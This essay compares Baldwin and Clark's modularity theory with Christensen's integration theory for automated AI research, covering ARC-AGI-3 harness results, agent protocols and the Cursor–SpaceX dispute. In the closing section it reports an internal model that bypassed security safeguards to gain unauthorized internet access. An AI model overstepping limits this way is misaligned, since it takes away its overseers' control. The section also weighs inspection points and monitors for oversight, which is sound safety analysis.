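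Baldwin later explained the pattern by the cost of doing business across a boundary between firms. People who design something together constantly exchange drafts, measurements and guesses, and no two firms could write a contract for each exchange. At some places in a design, which Baldwin calls thin crossing points, so little has to pass from one side to the other that the two sides can define it, count it and agree on a price. These points usually lie between modules, so module boundaries are usually the cheapest places to divide work between firms. IBM created many thin crossing points at once when it standardized the connections in System/360.

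Colfer and Baldwin's review also found exceptions to mirroring. Some buyers and suppliers design a part together, share what they know and divide the gains, relying on long-term contracts and personal trust instead of a thin interface. A close-knit team inside one firm can also build a modular product if it sees a benefit. Partial mirroring was common and often profitable, while firms that mirrored too strictly could do worse.

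A thin interface therefore makes an outside supplier possible but not inevitable. In automated research, a laboratory can reorganize its agents in minutes by changing their instructions, but changing a supplier takes negotiation. When the design changes, we should expect the division of work among agents to adjust to it quickly and the division among companies to adjust more slowly.

### Predictions for four boundaries

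We have to derive the predictions ourselves, since the theories came from industries such as computers and disk drives.

| Boundary | Baldwin and Clark predict | Christensen predicts | Observed in late 2026 | Would count against Baldwin and Clark | Would count against Christensen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a model | Integrated, because the parts depend on each other | Integrated, because models fall short of need | Laboratories train each model as a whole | Models stay undivided even after their parts have stable interfaces and separate tests | Models made of separately developed parts take the lead during the shortfall |
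| Model and harness | Modular, because new models arrive often and are quick to test | Integrated until agents are good enough | A provider's own features add a great deal, but an outside harness reports a similar score | Over several releases, users who can switch models do no better than users tied to one provider | General-purpose harnesses match providers' own on work that agents still do badly |
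| One agent and another | Separate agents wherever each one's work has its own cheap test | One agent until it is good enough, then several | Teams gain on some work that splits naturally and lose on some sequential work | Replacing agents one at a time improves a system no faster than redesigning it whole | At equal cost, teams win during the shortfall and lose after it |
| Laboratory and suppliers | Specialized suppliers at standard interfaces | Laboratories make the parts that limit performance and buy the rest | Laboratories trade with rivals, but also replace outside software and hold back some top models | Self-sufficient laboratories pull ahead although good outside parts would fit | Laboratories that buy the limiting part keep up with those that design it |

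### Inside the model

Training adjusts all of a model's parameters together. Nobody fixes in advance what the numbers passing from one layer to the next should mean, and their meaning changes when a laboratory trains a new model from scratch. Moving a middle layer between two models trained this way would almost certainly produce nonsense. Even mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their subnetworks, are less modular than their name suggests, because laboratories usually train the experts jointly with the router that chooses among them.

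Both theories predict that laboratories will train models whole. In the option-value formula, this is because retesting takes an enormous amount of work, since a change to one layer can affect everything the model does. Christensen's theory implies that a model with fixed internal interfaces would lose to one without them as long as customers want more capability. The two theories would make different predictions only if models became good enough for most work. If laboratories still trained them whole at that point, the dependencies between parts would explain it better than a shortfall in capability.

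However, developers can add options around the model by freezing its parameters and training a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, for a single task. If the adapter doesn't help, they can remove it and still have the original model. This is a small-scale version of Baldwin's platform system, which has an integrated core and optional parts.

### Between model and harness

The clearest evidence at this boundary comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, infer the goal and plan, and is scored on how many actions it takes compared with the number people take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's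 hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
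| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are the best results from each harness. At equal reasoning effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. On games solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

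The explanation is that the Standard harness discards information the model needs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with these features, so they learn to rely on memory that the harness must supply.

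This looks like strong support for Christensen. In the formula for the delay between integrated and modular products, λ is the share of performance lost to the interfaces. It would be 36 percent for Astra at maximum effort and 65 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. (The two figures don't show a trend, because they come from different sets of games and Astra was close to the maximum score.)

However, the neutral harness may have done badly because it lacked a good memory, not because it was neutral. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source harness that saves each board to a text file, keeps a log of the game, and lets the model search the log and run its own programs. The developers claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with this harness, compared with its official 30.16 percent. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the developers'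 25 games appear to be the public set. The harness also gives the model tools that the Standard one withholds. Even so, the result suggests that an outside developer can supply enough memory without designing the model. OpenAI's features are also settings in its public programming interface that any customer can turn on.

A laboratory that changes models can keep using a text log, because the new model can read what the old one wrote. Hidden reasoning is useful only to a system that can interpret it, and OpenAI's customers can't read it. A laboratory that relied on hidden reasoning as memory would probably lose part of its project record if it switched providers partway through a project.

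We can estimate how much the freedom to switch providers is worth. Suppose two providers are equally good on average, but the score of each new model typically differs from the trend by 10 points, independently of the other's. A laboratory that always uses the better model scores about 5.6 points more, on average, than one tied to a single provider. With three providers, the advantage is about 8.5 points. A harness designed for one provider's models must add more than this to justify the loss of choice. A gain of 36 points would be more than enough, but only if a general-purpose harness could not provide the same gain.

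### Between agents and tools

Shared protocols make it easier to connect parts from different developers. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it the following spring. A program that uses the protocol lists the tools it offers and the inputs each one expects, so a harness can call them without a custom connector for that pair. If ten harnesses each needed a separate connector for a hundred tools, developers would have to write 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, they only have to make 110 programs compatible with it. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, similarly lets agents exchange tasks and results without revealing how they work inside.

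These protocols are design rules, and their spread supports Baldwin and Clark's theory. But they specify the form of a message, not its meaning. An analysis tool can return a valid table of errors that leaves out the readings for each layer, and the project on layer caps would stall as it did before. A protocol therefore helps most with tools whose results are easy to specify, such as a literature search or a training run.

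The evidence on modularity between agents is largely inconclusive. The tests of teams did not measure the upgrades that Baldwin and Clark's prediction is about. A ceiling on the benefit of teams would count against Christensen's theory, but that ceiling is still uncertain.

### Between laboratories and outside firms

Cursor, a coding tool in which developers could use models from several laboratories, shows how a firm's boundary can change while the technical interface stays the same. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, was buying Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and it was already training a model with Cursor.

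The purchase closed on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide future ones, including Astra. The company gave no technical reason. It said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

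In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the consultancy IDC interpreted this as a push to integrate models and harnesses more closely. But when the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra. The deal also strengthens protections around how customers may use the models and their outputs. SpaceX says it is committed to supporting a variety of outside models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

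The outcome partly supports both theories. SpaceX brought a model developer and a harness developer under one owner and had them train a model jointly, as Christensen would expect. It also kept the option of using its competitors' models, as Baldwin and Clark would expect. The dispute was about something neither theory emphasizes. A programming interface specifies the form of requests and answers, but the supplier can't easily verify what the customer does with the answers, such as using them to train a competing model. The commercial relationship therefore required trust, even though the technical interface was simple.

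OpenAI has not explained why it reversed its decision. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centers to it. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. SpaceX would then supply one competitor while buying from another, which is possible only because computing and model access both have fairly standard interfaces.

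Christensen's prediction is about parts that are not good enough. A laboratory that rents computing may just need more of a part that already works well, so renting may not conflict with his prediction even if computing is what limits research. It would be harder to reconcile his prediction with a laboratory that rented its most important model from a competitor and still kept up with that competitor.

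Open-weight models offer some protection against a dispute like Cursor's. Their developers publish the parameters, so a laboratory can keep a copy, run it on its own computers and modify it. The supplier can stop releasing new versions but can't switch off a copy the laboratory already has. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which might be enough to adapt a coding tool but not to finish a long series of experiments that all have to use the same model. For routine work, an open model only needs to be good enough, but it is a weaker substitute for a better closed model where the laboratory needs the most capable one it can get.

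Outsiders can't always get that model at the same time as its developer. OpenAI released Astra first to selected organizations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, but Cursor's own service didn't get it for about three months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of its lead as a result. An outside firm building a research agent can't tune its harness to a model until it has access. The delay gives laboratories an advantage that looks like the benefit of integrated design, even when it is due to fear of misuse.

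Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own wherever it can, as a security measure, and that Claude has sped this up. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the news. Suppose a program costs a laboratory $2 million a year to rent and adds $1 million a year in expected losses from break-ins through the supplier. The laboratory should keep renting if making its own version would cost $6 million a year, but it should make its own if AI cuts that cost to $2.5 million.

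Both theories can accommodate this without a change in design. The new program can have the same interfaces as the old one, so the system stays modular while the firm becomes more vertically integrated. If many laboratories did the same, suppliers would disappear even though their products still fit. We could count that against Baldwin and Clark only after ruling out security and falling software costs as the cause.

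### A standard that moves

Christensen's theory depends on when a product's performance catches up with need. In most of his examples, the product doesn't affect how fast either one grows. An automated research system affects both. Its findings can improve the next version, which raises performance. If a laboratory's competitors have similar systems, the competitors improve too, and the laboratory then needs better research than before to keep up.

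This affects some stages of research more than others. A coding service is good enough when its programs reliably meet the specification, and a competitor's progress does little to change that. But the value of research direction, meaning the choice of which questions to pursue, depends partly on whether the laboratory finds something useful before others do.

If performance grows by s a year and need grows by d, the time until performance suffices is:

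years = ln(need today / performance today) / ln[(1 + s)/(1 + d)]

The table uses invented rates and assumes that the laboratory needs twice the performance it has today.

| Type of work | How fast need grows | Performance grows 20% a year | Performance grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5% a year | 5.2 years | 1.9 years |
| Direction, some competition | nine-tenths as fast as performance | 41 years | 20 years |
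| Direction, full competition | as fast as performance | never | never |

With faster progress, performance becomes good enough for routine work much sooner. It doesn't become good enough for choosing research directions any sooner under full competition, because competitors' gains cancel the laboratory's own. A lead over competitors would help while it lasted.

Laboratories appear to judge themselves against each other. In its filing for a stock market listing, quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause in training had hurt its competitive position. Business Standard also describes a project in which Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits with no human input between rounds, because an automatic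 evaluator scored every attempt. Sufficiency could come early in this kind of work.

Progress in routine work may also make the other stages more important. A laboratory that can run ten times as many experiments can waste ten times as much computing on poor questions, so good judgment becomes more valuable. But if experiments became cheap enough, the laboratory could test nearly every idea and would have less need to choose well.

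Laboratories can slow this feedback deliberately. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days for large advances. If a laboratory produced such a model every 120 days, the 14-day rule would keep its newest model out of this research for about 12 percent of the time, and the proposed law would do so for 50 to 75 percent. During the wait, safety research could use the new model while capability research continued with the old one, so the laboratory would benefit from a harness that accepts either model.

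### A mixed prediction

Together, the theories suggest that routine stages will become modular first. A laboratory can specify fairly well what results it needs from literature searches, coding and running experiments, so it can replace these services one at a time and buy some from outside. One research agent, running on the best model available to the laboratory, would choose questions, design experiments and interpret results. The model itself would remain integrated. Standard protocols would connect the agent to its tools, but the way it remembers a long project might remain specific to one provider.

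This prediction would be wrong if laboratories kept routine services tightly integrated with one model even after those services became good enough. It would also be wrong if the best research direction came from a chain of bounded services, with no single agent keeping track of the whole project.

The strongest argument for fully integrated systems is that models may take over the work of the parts around them. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote programs to find paths, plan combat and predict the guards' patrols. In the Strands Agents test, Claude Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts for 25 games, or about 29 per game. If a model can make the tools it needs for each project, a laboratory has less reason to maintain permanent services or buy them from suppliers. A new model would also improve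 every stage at once, so the laboratory would rarely have reason to keep one old service while replacing another. Competition would keep raising the standard, so any performance lost at a fixed interface would continue to matter.

The best argument for fully modular systems is that no provider stays ahead for long. A laboratory that can change models quickly benefits from every provider's progress. Its services also become easier to connect, because a model can write the software that links them. Baldwin argued that a modular platform can accept components from many firms without losing efficiency, and that this openness multiplies its options. If research agents also learned to keep complete written records, an agent from another provider could take over at any stage, which would reduce the main advantage of keeping one agent on a project.

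The scripts have features of both modular and integrated designs. The model can change them one at a time, as in a modular design, but it designs them together and may never use them again. Baldwin and Clark's design rules are worth the effort of setting them because designers reuse an interface for years. A model that can create a new interface whenever it needs one may get some of the benefits of modularity without a lasting standard that outside suppliers could build to.

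### The price of points for inspection

Drexler recommended services partly for safety. When bounded services exchange specifications, code and reports, people or monitoring software can read the exchanges and stop suspicious requests. They can also limit each service to the access it needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build it, including how well they can look inside a model. An interface gives them a record of what goes in and comes out, though it doesn't show what happens inside.

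If integrated systems perform better, a laboratory has to give up some performance to keep these points for inspection. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how large that loss could be. Astra scored 36 points higher at maximum effort when the harness could preserve reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. But the Strands Agents result suggests that the loss may be much smaller with a better interface, since that harness kept its long-term record in files that people can open. Those files are still incomplete, because they leave out the model's private reasoning between entries.

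A readable record can also be hard to understand. In the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize worked out what these meant in a simple game, but a human inspector might not be able to understand shorthand for a month of research. The laboratory would therefore have to specify the language of the notes as well as where it reads them, which could reduce performance further.

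A laboratory should accept the loss if it is smaller than the harm that inspection prevents:

λ × V < r × p × L

λ is again the share of performance lost to the interfaces, and V is the yearly value of the research. On the other side, p is the yearly chance of a serious failure, L is the damage it would do, and r is the share of such failures that inspection would prevent. Suppose the research is worth $100 million a year, there is a 1 percent chance of a failure that does $5 billion of damage, and inspection would prevent 40 percent of such failures. Inspection is then worth $20 million a year, so fixed interfaces are worthwhile if they cost less than 20 percent of performance. But if the laboratory would bear only a tenth of the damage itself, it has a financial reason to keep them only if they cost less than 2 percent.

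Competition makes this worse, because a laboratory that accepts the loss may fall behind one that doesn't. A common requirement would remove some of that disadvantage, and OpenAI argues for industry-wide standards for this reason. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside laboratories with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could check a research system more easily if it kept readable records at fixed points. But a rule that prescribed the exact interfaces might lock in poor ones.

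Inspection also works only if the system can't get around it. Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused training in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorized internet access. A laboratory therefore has to enforce its interfaces with separate access controls, as well as instructing its agents to use those interfaces. An inspector that runs on the same model as the service it checks may also miss the faults that the service missed, so the laboratory may need a different model, or a person, to inspect the most important points.
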